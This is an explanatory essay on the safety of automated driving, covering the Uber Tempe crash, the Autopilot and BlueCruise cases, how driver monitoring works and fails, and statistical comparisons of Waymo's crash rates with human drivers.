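On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, had an automated driving system that Uber hoped would eventually need no driver. Until then, an Uber employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat as the backup, with much the same job as the driver of a Level 2 car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, obtained the car's data and the video of the operator. This table summarizes the sequence of events in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

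| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Computer | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg and labels her a vehicle | Looking down since about 6 seconds before impact |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar labels her an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Label changes to vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Label alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
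| 2.6 | 44.6 | Label changes to bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Switches off as the operator takes over | Takes the wheel |

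The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it treated her as stationary or predicted that she would travel along the next lane. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software never detected that she was walking into the car's path.

Uber had added the one-second pause because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The operator was supposed to respond to the emergency during that second, but the car didn't alert her when the pause began. If a collision was still unavoidable after the pause, the system would only slow the car gradually, even though hard braking might have made the impact less severe. Braking at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the collision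 speed from 39 to about 17 miles per hour, if the brakes had reached full force instantly. But Uber also limited how quickly braking force could increase, and within that limit the collision speed would still have been about 35 miles per hour.

Uber disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, and relied on the human driver as the backup. Both companies thought the two systems were incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its own system working, assuming ideal sensors. In the simulations, the car avoided her in 17 cases and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

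The operator was watching a television programme on her phone, according to records from the streaming service. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. Nothing in that experience would have taught her to expect an emergency. But she had put the phone within reach before setting off, so her attention had not simply faded after half an hour of trying to watch the road.

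Uber made the lapse more likely and harder to catch. It had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. Less than five months before the crash, it also cut the operators in each car from two to one, as Fortune (2019) reported, while General Motors' Cruise still used two. The NTSB listed Uber's poor supervision and its lack of measures against complacency among the contributing causes. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, added real-time monitoring and rewrote the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

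### Key Largo, 2019, and Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot along a dark rural road in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

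At 62 miles per hour, a driver who takes one second to respond has to see a hazard from about 83 metres away, or three seconds before reaching it, to stop in time. A driver who spends those three seconds searching the floor cannot stop before reaching the hazard.

The families sued Tesla. Their lawyer argued that the name Autopilot itself showed a willingness to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. The jury also heard Elon Musk's public claims about the system. Tesla replied that its car had no defect and that McGee alone was to blame. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrides the speed control, and his eyes were off the road.

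In August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists damages of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, a total of $242.6 million. Tesla's partial share of the fault did not reduce the punitive damages. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026).

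Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to reverse the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, that limit would be about $128 million. A coalition of business groups objects to a legal duty to fit "non-standard automotive features" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026). The Chamber's case page still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

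The two sides disagree mainly about foreseeable misuse. Tesla's position has some force, since McGee knew he was supposed to watch the road and chose to look for a phone. But a company that sells a system requiring constant attention can predict that some drivers will stop watching the road. It also decides how closely to monitor them and what to call the product. The jury's division of fault reflects both points better than either side's argument does, whatever one thinks of the $200 million.

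The driver's use of the accelerator is again at issue in a crash in Katy, Texas. On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left the road at high speed, crossed a yard and drove through the wall of a house, killing Martha Avila, who was inside. The driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using automated driving. Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, said the driver pressed the accelerator and kept pressing it after the crash. According to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026), investigators had not verified Elluswamy's claim. NHTSA sent its special crash investigations team.

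Even if Elluswamy is right, the driver's reason for pressing the pedal is still unknown. He may have wanted to go faster or been trying to brake. Always letting the driver overrule the computer protects against the computer's errors, but it also means that a driver's mistake can put everyone at risk.

### How a car checks that its driver is watching

Driver monitoring is meant to keep the human backup awake and attentive. The older method measures torque, the small twist that hands apply to the steering wheel. If the sensor detects none for a while, the car shows a message, then sounds an alarm, and eventually slows down or locks the driver out of the system. Torque is a poor measure of attention because a careful driver with a light grip may apply too little, while someone reading a phone can apply enough by nudging the wheel every few seconds. Some owners have hung weights on the wheel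 to fool the sensor.

The newer method uses a camera that faces the driver. Software estimates the driver's head position and gaze direction, and starts a timer when the driver looks away from the road. This measures attention much more directly, but drivers can cover the camera or wear glasses that hide their eyes. The camera also cannot detect whether a driver looking at the road is thinking about it.

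The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has studied how people adapt to attention warnings. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes two experiments. In one, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. According to Fast Company Middle East, they took around three seconds on average to respond, usually by nudging the wheel. About half of the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel.

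Quartz reports that the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64% between the first week and the fourth, while initial reminders rose by 26% and drivers took their hands off the wheel again sooner after each reminder. If drivers had been paying more attention, initial reminders should have fallen too. It is more likely that they had learned how long they could ignore the reminders and how to stop them.

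The second experiment gave 29 volunteers a Volvo with a system called Pilot Assist for a month. The researchers divided them into three groups, one of which was distracted more than 30% of the time it used the system, throughout the month. An earlier Volvo study, described in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, found that drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. They were also 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

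The volunteers were few and knew that researchers were recording them, so the percentages may not hold for all owners. But being watched probably made them pay more attention, which suggests that drivers in ordinary use are no more attentive than these volunteers were.

Distraction matters less if the automation prevents more crashes than the inattention causes. In 2024 IIHS and its sister institute, which analyses insurance claims, reported no convincing evidence from Nissan and BMW cars that partial automation prevents crashes beyond those that features such as automatic emergency braking already prevent. A real benefit might have been too small to detect, or inattention might have cancelled it. Tesla's own collision statistics look far better, but they don't separate the effect of the software from the effects of where it is used and who is driving. For now the evidence supports treating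 partial automation as a convenience rather than a safety feature.

### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA had by then tried to make Tesla improve its monitoring. In August 2021 the agency opened an investigation into Autopilot after Teslas using it repeatedly hit stationary emergency vehicles. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a part, and concluded that Autopilot's checks on driver attention were too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely.

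In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over 2 million cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States, although it did not accept the agency's analysis. The remedy, an over-the-air update, made the warnings more prominent, added checks when the driver switched on automatic steering, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings.

When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy works. Cars with the update had continued to crash, and the agency's first tests had raised concerns. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it.

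A proper test of the update would compare crash rates per mile before and after it. Further crashes alone do not prove that it failed, because even a good remedy for inattention would not prevent them all. There was still good reason to doubt the update, because drivers in the IIHS experiment already had plenty of warnings and learned to answer them faster. More prominent warnings are likely to help drivers whose attention has drifted without their noticing, but much less likely to help those who have decided to read messages.

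### Ford's BlueCruise

Two crashes in early 2024 show that a camera does not solve the problem either, and that the problem extends beyond Tesla. Both involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines both. In San Antonio, Texas, the Ford hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane and killed its driver, who had possibly stopped because he was drunk. In Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars and killed both drivers. In both crashes, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered before impact.

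BlueCruise watches the driver's eyes and gives a warning after five continuous seconds of looking away. But any look at the road lasting at least 0.2 seconds reset the timer. A driver could therefore avoid warnings indefinitely while watching the road 4% of the time, by repeatedly looking away for 4.8 seconds and glancing back for 0.2 seconds.

The San Antonio driver came uncomfortably close to that. He was following directions to a charging station, and the car recorded where he looked in the last five seconds:

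- navigation screen, 1.4 seconds
- road, 0.4 seconds
- navigation screen, 1.6 seconds
- road, 0.4 seconds
- navigation screen, 1.0 second
- road, 0.2 seconds.

The driver looked at the road for one of the five seconds in which the car travelled about 167 metres at 74.7 miles per hour. The software classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. In the 30 seconds before the crash, he had received two warnings for longer looks away, and the NTSB estimates that his eyes were off the road for 14 to 20 of those seconds.

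Under the protocol of Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, a car's monitoring system should warn a driver whose glances away from the road total 10 seconds in any 30-second period. The count resets only when the driver looks back at the road for two seconds. The San Antonio driver would probably have set off that warning.

In the Philadelphia crash, the camera classed the driver as looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before impact. An image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put a test driver in the same position and found that the system could not distinguish looking at a phone held there from looking at the road. She had also been drinking and was driving at 72 miles per hour through roadworks with a limit of 45, so better monitoring might not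 have saved anyone. According to Shepardson, Ford pointed to her drinking and said it would seriously consider the board's recommendations.

These lapses were so dangerous because the automation could not be relied on to brake for a stationary car at high speed. Ford designed its adaptive cruise control, which sets the car's speed under BlueCruise, to disregard vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving when the car is traveling above 65 miles per hour. This keeps the car from braking for signs and bridges. Ford told investigators that it would not expect the current generation of its separate automatic emergency braking system to react to a stationary car at high speed in the dark. Drivers could also switch off automatic emergency braking and keep using BlueCruise.

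Yet Ford allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 miles per hour. Between 65 and 80, the driver was the only dependable protection against a stopped car, and the owner's manual did not say that the cruise control would not respond to one. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously, but this limitation stays hidden until a stopped car appears. A driver who has watched BlueCruise slow smoothly behind moving traffic for months has good reason to expect it to slow again. In both cases the car directly ahead of the Ford swerved around the obstacle, although in Philadelphia that car's driver then lost control and hit the barriers.

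The NTSB has recommended that Ford keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is driving, stop the system from speeding excessively and count repeated short glances away from the road. It also wants federal guidelines that match a system's top speed to what it can detect. This last idea is the most useful because it would reduce the driver's task instead of demanding more vigilance.

The Ford cases also help to explain why Tesla dominates the crash data. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later when investigators called. Its cars did not alert the company automatically when an airbag inflated, whereas Tesla's cars usually report crashes automatically. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 reports of Level 2 crashes under the Standing General Order, about 85% of the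 total, and Ford filed 35. These totals cannot show whose system is safest, because Tesla's systems may well have driven more miles and the NTSB thinks the gap between companies partly reflects how they find out about crashes.

### Sleeping drivers and version 15

A sleeping driver cannot act as a backup. Soha reports that in 2026 NBC News found dozens of videos of people who appeared to be asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them posted that year. Other clips showed drivers using laptops or playing games with FSD on. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the transportation secretary to demand action. He complained that drivers could fool the monitoring by covering the cabin camera or wearing sunglasses.

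He also objected to a message in some Teslas that tells a drowsy driver to stay focused while using FSD. A tired person could read this as advice to switch FSD on. A car that steers itself may be safer for someone nodding off on a motorway, at least for the next few minutes, but it makes it easier to keep driving instead of stopping to rest. The message should tell the driver to pull over.

Videos are weak evidence of how common this is, because some may be staged and people share the shocking ones. They do suggest that the monitoring can fail to wake or stop a driver, which fits one man's statement that he was asleep when his Tesla hit a patrol car in California in October.

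According to the release notes that Teslarati reproduces, the camera in version 15 of FSD can check attention more often when the driver wears a hat or sunglasses, which should close one of the gaps that Krishnamoorthi described. The update also makes monitoring less strict in the "higher speed driver profiles", the settings in which FSD drives faster. Tesla has not said how much less strict, or what evidence supports the change. A faster car covers more road during each glance away, so speed is a reason to make monitoring stricter, though drivers who choose those settings may have found the warnings a nuisance.

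Tesla can make this change by software update because the United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The NTSB asked NHTSA in 2020 to help develop a standard and then make it compulsory. NHTSA told the NTSB in July 2025 that it had the expertise to write one on its own, but by the end of March 2026 it had not begun to turn its research into a rule.

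## Waymo's driverless taxis compared with human drivers

Waymo's taxis are Level 4 and have no human driver to correct the software's mistakes, so their crash record is easier to interpret than Tesla's. The company began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and has since expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other American cities.

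### How a Waymo car drives

A Waymo car combines cameras with radar and lidar, a laser sensor that Tesla doesn't use. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* describes the fifth-generation system, in use since 2020, which has radars around the body and two camera systems on top. The sensors' coverage largely overlaps, so when glare or fog weakens one, another can often compensate.

The car also carries a detailed map of the streets it serves, including lanes, kerbs and traffic signals. The software matches sensor readings to the map to work out exactly where the car is and where to look for a traffic light. Neural networks detect other road users and predict their movements, then the software chooses a path. The map goes out of date whenever a road crew puts out cones, so the software has to rely on the sensors when the two differ.

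In a confusing situation, the car can contact a remote assistant, who Waymo says supplies extra information about the surroundings. The assistant might confirm that a lane is closed while the car continues to drive itself. Waymo also says that an independent audit found these arrangements in line with good industry practice. Remote assistance helps when the car can wait a few seconds for an answer, but an assistant could not respond in time to an emergency such as a child running out between parked cars.

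### Building a fair comparison

A crash rate is crashes divided by miles driven, so comparing two rates requires four numbers, each of which is easy to get wrong.

Until June 2025 the Standing General Order made companies report almost any contact, whereas human drivers often don't report crashes even when the law requires it. In 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. Comparing all of Waymo's reports with police records would therefore make its cars look far worse than they are. Researchers can avoid this by counting only crashes that caused an injury or inflated an airbag, or by reading each report and discarding the trivial ones.

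Police records miss some injuries too. NHTSA estimates that drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes. If police record 68 out of every 100, the true rate is

recorded rate × 1/0.68 ≈ recorded rate × 1.47.

The correction raises the rate for human drivers by almost half, so it matters a good deal whether a study applies it. The correction is also a national estimate, and reporting habits may differ between cities.

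Comparisons can also go wrong by confusing crashes with crashed vehicles. When two cars collide, police record one crash but two vehicles. A taxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the human rate has to count vehicles as well. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Comparing a taxi fleet with the lower figure would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

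A fair comparison uses miles driven on similar roads, so a national average is a poor benchmark for a service that works mostly in cities. Waymo is the only company that publishes enough mileage for outsiders to make this comparison.

### Waymo's own results

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a driver in the five areas the company reports on. According to Waymo, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. They also had 82% fewer crashes that inflated an airbag in any vehicle, and 95% fewer that seriously injured or killed someone.

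The human benchmark comes from police records and official traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers count only passenger vehicles and exclude motorways. They give more weight to the parts of each county where Waymo's cars drive most. They apply the correction for unreported crashes to the injury figures but not to the airbag or serious-injury figures. Peer-reviewed journals have published the method, and the underlying crash reports are public, so other researchers can repeat the calculation.

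| Area | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's rate is fairly similar in every city, but the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The percentage for each city therefore depends heavily on the benchmark, and any error in the benchmark would change it a lot.

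The 95% figure is based on only three crashes, where the benchmark predicts about 58. Allowing for chance alone, the data are consistent at 95% confidence with a long-run average of up to about 8.8 crashes over this distance, which would still be 85% below the human rate. Waymo may also have missed some cases, because it confirms serious injuries from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't obtain the report in time. Three missing cases would double the count but still leave it 90% below the benchmark.

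### The Insurance Institute's recount

The IIHS preprint by Teoh and colleagues relies on Waymo for mileage but makes its own judgement of the crashes. The three researchers sorted 736 Level 4 crashes by whether a reasonable person would have reported them to the police, accepting a verdict when two of the three agreed and discussing the remaining cases. Their final count includes the "maybes", and contains 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024:

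64 ÷ 49.96 ≈ 1.28 per million miles.

Waymo's rate of police-reported crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same urban areas, who had 4.06 per million miles. Both rates exclude motorway driving.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
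| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The overall comparison holds after adjusting for where the cars drove. Waymo did more than half of this driving in Phoenix, while the human miles were spread differently. At each city's human crash rate, the miles Waymo drove would have produced about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

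The researchers' sorting would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. Of the 372 driverless Waymo crashes they sorted, about 203 would have to be reportable to match the human rate, more than three times as many as they judged reportable. As a check, they looked for mentions of the police in the reports from all the companies. Reports mentioned the police for 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable and 16% of those they had rejected.

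The results for individual cities are much less certain. The two crashes in Austin are consistent with a crash rate from about one-eighth to nearly four times the human rate. In San Francisco, Waymo had 25 crashes against an expected 38, which could reflect a true reduction of 4% to 58%.

### Why 68% and 82% are not rival answers

The IIHS figure of 68% covers every crash serious enough to report, including those that only damaged vehicles, while Waymo's 82% covers crashes that hurt someone. The two figures also come from different periods, since Waymo drove most of its 271 million miles after the IIHS data end.

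For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's. The agreement is partly luck, so it is weaker confirmation than it appears. IIHS puts the rates at 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, while Waymo puts them at 0.67 and 3.77. Both of Waymo's numbers are about two and a half times as high, so the ratios are similar. IIHS tended to exclude Waymo crashes in which someone complained of pain but left the scene, and it did not correct the human rate for injuries that police never heard about.

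In San Francisco, the comparison depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo puts the injury rate for human drivers there at 6.71 per million miles, about five times the IIHS figure of 1.27. Removing Waymo's correction for unreported crashes lowers its figure to about 4.6, still 3.6 times the IIHS figure. Geography probably explains much of the remaining gap. The IIHS benchmark covers the whole urbanized area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo's gives most weight to the streets its cars use. IIHS also noticed that the official mileage for San Francisco changed sharply in 2024, possibly because of an error.

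Waymo's benchmark is probably closer to the truth for central San Francisco, where driving is hard. A more pessimistic estimate compares Waymo's own rate of 0.67 with the IIHS human rate. Corrected for unreported injuries, the human rate is 1.27 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 1.87, and Waymo's is 64% lower. This is only a rough check because the periods don't match, but it suggests that Waymo's advantage in the city is real, while the 90% figure in its table depends on a benchmark that needs more scrutiny.

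### Insurance claims

Insurance claims provide a safety measure that does not depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers. Over Waymo's first 3.8 million miles, property-damage claims were 76% less frequent than for human drivers, and there were no injury claims. A second study covered 25.3 million miles. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, reports that this study found nine property-damage claims and two injury claims, rates 88% and 92% lower than for human drivers.

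The second study also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions in this comparison were only slightly smaller, at 86% and 90%, so the age of the average human-driven car explains little of Waymo's advantage.

However, these are liability claims, which people make when they think the other side was to blame. A car that other drivers often hit from behind will therefore have few claims against it. With only two injury claims against about 25 expected, the estimate is also uncertain, and the true reduction could be as small as 71%.

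### Crash types and empty cars

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the types of crashes rather than how often they happen, so he did not need mileage data and could include every company that reports crashes of automated driving systems. He used a large language model to sort the reports into the federal crash types, then compared 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of crashes recorded by police.

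Two differences held under all his definitions of a reportable crash. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, made up a share of the automated vehicles' crashes 0.23 to 0.46 times as large as their share of human drivers' crashes. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 0.19 to 0.56. In the more serious rear-end collisions, the automated vehicle was hit from behind about eight times as often as it hit the vehicle in front, whereas the two are equally common for human-driven vehicles.

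A share doesn't measure how often crashes happen, but Waymo's mileage-based figures fit the pattern. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 predicted by the benchmark, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169. The software seldom runs into things or misjudges a gap, but it can do little to stop an inattentive driver from hitting the car from behind.

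IIHS found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often per mile than other cars, although the sample was small enough that there may be no difference. If Waymo's cars were causing these collisions by braking unexpectedly, they ought to be hit more often than other cars.

Jang also measured something that flatters driverless cars. About half of the driverless vehicles that crashed had nobody inside, because they were on their way to a passenger or a depot. An empty car has fewer people to injure. Someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% of human ones, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. When he kept only the driverless cars with passengers, the injury share rose to 44% and the gap shrank to 21.8 points. Empty cars therefore account for

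(37.5 − 21.8) ÷ 37.5 ≈ 42%

of the apparent difference in severity. This does not mean that 42% of Waymo's safety advantage disappears, because the calculation starts after a crash has already occurred. As a rough guide, if all of Waymo's crashes caused injuries as often as those of occupied cars, its injury rate would rise from 0.67 to about 1.04 per million miles. That is still 72% below the benchmark. Waymo's airbag results support this, since its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and those crashes also fell by 82%.

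Empty trips spare people the risk of injury, which is a real benefit, but they also add traffic. Waymo argues that its cars would have to raise total mileage by more than 80% before they caused a net increase in crashes, and calls that unrealistic. This figure understates Waymo's case where its cars replace human drivers. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes against 3.77 for human drivers over the same distance, so each human mile replaced would have to generate more than five Waymo miles before injury crashes increased. But when a cheap taxi draws someone off a train, it replaces no human driving, so every mile adds some risk.

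### Being in a crash and causing it

All of these rates count the crashes a car was in, whoever caused them. Waymo said that on 26 July 2026 a car struck a pedestrian pushing a cart across a Los Angeles street, then swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo (ABC7 San Francisco, *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California*, 2026). Waymo classifies a crash by the worst injury to anyone in the whole sequence of collisions, so this will count as a serious-injury crash for Waymo if the police report confirms a serious injury.

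Counting all of Waymo's crashes, regardless of fault, is the right way to compare rates, because the human figures include blameless drivers too. Leaving out crashes that Waymo's cars did not cause would unfairly favor Waymo. Fault is still worth studying separately, because it helps to show what the software does badly.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* sorts 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or inflated an airbag:

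- in 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind
- in 12, someone hit a stopped Waymo from another direction
- in 12, someone hit a moving Waymo
- in 2, nobody touched the Waymo
- in 4, the fault was mixed or unclear.

Only one of the 78 cases involved a moving Waymo that ran into someone and plausibly shared the blame. The car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, after braking from 17 to 6 miles per hour. Most of the other possible mistakes involved stopping in a bad place or for too long.

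IIHS reached a similar result with its 64 driverless crashes, judging that the Waymo was the main contributor in five and might have been in another five. Both reviews rely on reports that Waymo wrote, which Jang's work suggests treating with caution. He instructed a language model to ignore blame and use the point of contact to decide which vehicle had struck the other. The contact data showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other in 26 crashes, but the model gave that answer for only seven of them. The wording of the companies' reports had apparently affected its answers, and might affect a human reader's judgment too.

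### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Deaths are so rare per mile that even a large fleet produces little evidence about them. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, worked out how far automated cars would have to drive to prove themselves. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a fleet has a death rate of r per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is

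e^(−rn).

To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, the chance of such a clean record at the human rate must be no more than 5%. That requires rn to be about 3, so

n ≈ 3 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026 and drives millions more every week, so it has certainly passed that mark. But the calculation holds only if nobody has died. Waymo does not list fatal crashes separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a meaningful result. By the end of June it had three confirmed crashes with a serious injury or a death, any of which may have been fatal.

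At least one person has died since. On 7 August 2026 an SUV in Dallas struck a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) and Ardary's *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo* (2026). The SUV appears to have started the sequence, but a count of crashes involving Waymos would still include this one. Dallas is outside the five areas in Waymo's published comparison.

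The mileage needed rises with each fatal crash and also depends on what the benchmark counts. The blog Driverless Future argues that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, which would make the requirement 291 million miles. A fleet's record should be compared with a count of vehicles in fatal crashes. The IIHS data show 4,895 such vehicles in 222 billion human-driven miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles, in Waymo's cities and excluding motorways. This table applies the same 95% test to both rates.

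| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed at 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

The right-hand column is the fairer comparison for Waymo. By that standard, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's record to June already passes the test if one of its three serious crashes was fatal, but not if all three were. The result depends on a handful of crashes, most of which may have been someone else's fault.

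Passing would also show only that Waymo is no worse than people. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles, and criticises such estimates for using statistics that are inaccurate when crashes are few. A much larger improvement would take fewer miles to demonstrate. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but a company's simulation of its own product can't replace a fatality record. The large drop in serious injuries is better evidence that deaths will fall too, since many of the same errors cause both.

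### Driving that the figures leave out

IIHS president David Harkey says in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The results cover only Waymo and can't be applied to Tesla's robotaxis or Amazon's Zoox, which use different sensors and software and have driven far fewer miles. Waymo also chose where to begin, and none of the cities in its comparison gets much snow.

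Waymo's record is an average over many versions of its software. In his insurance paper, Jang points out that each release changes the risk, so experience with last year's cars is an imperfect guide to this year's. The human record is also an average, and it includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Beating that average would reduce harm overall, but a sober, attentive driver is a harder standard. Crash records can't show whether Waymo meets it because nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

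Motorways are the largest omission from Waymo's comparison. They account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the areas IIHS studied, and Waymo says it has driven too few miles on them for a statistical comparison. On a rainy morning in October 2025, according to Understanding AI, a routing error sent a Waymo not equipped for motorways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane just past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. About two minutes later, an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison excludes this crash both because it happened on a motorway and because nothing touched the Waymo.

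## Driverless taxis in closed lanes, at school buses and after a collision

Crash rates exclude incidents in which a driverless taxi drives through roadworks without hitting anyone. They also count each crash once, whatever the car does afterwards. They therefore miss some of the most worrying failures of driverless taxis, including one that contributed to the end of Waymo's main rival.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

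Cruise, a General Motors company, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. Cruise says its car could not have avoided hitting her. The software then classified the collision as a side impact, although the front of the car had hit her. The car pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres), dragging her. She survived with serious injuries.

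Pulling over is often a sensible response to a collision. After a side scrape, a car that stays in its lane may get hit again. But when a person is under the car, it has to stay where it is. The Cruise car pulled over because its software had mistaken the collision for one in which that would have been appropriate. A fallback offers little protection if it relies on the same mistaken estimate as the rest of the driving. A human driver might also have misjudged the impact, but would probably have got out to look.

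Crash statistics would record all this as one serious-injury crash that another driver started. A review of who caused the first impact could easily clear the Cruise car and miss the dragging.

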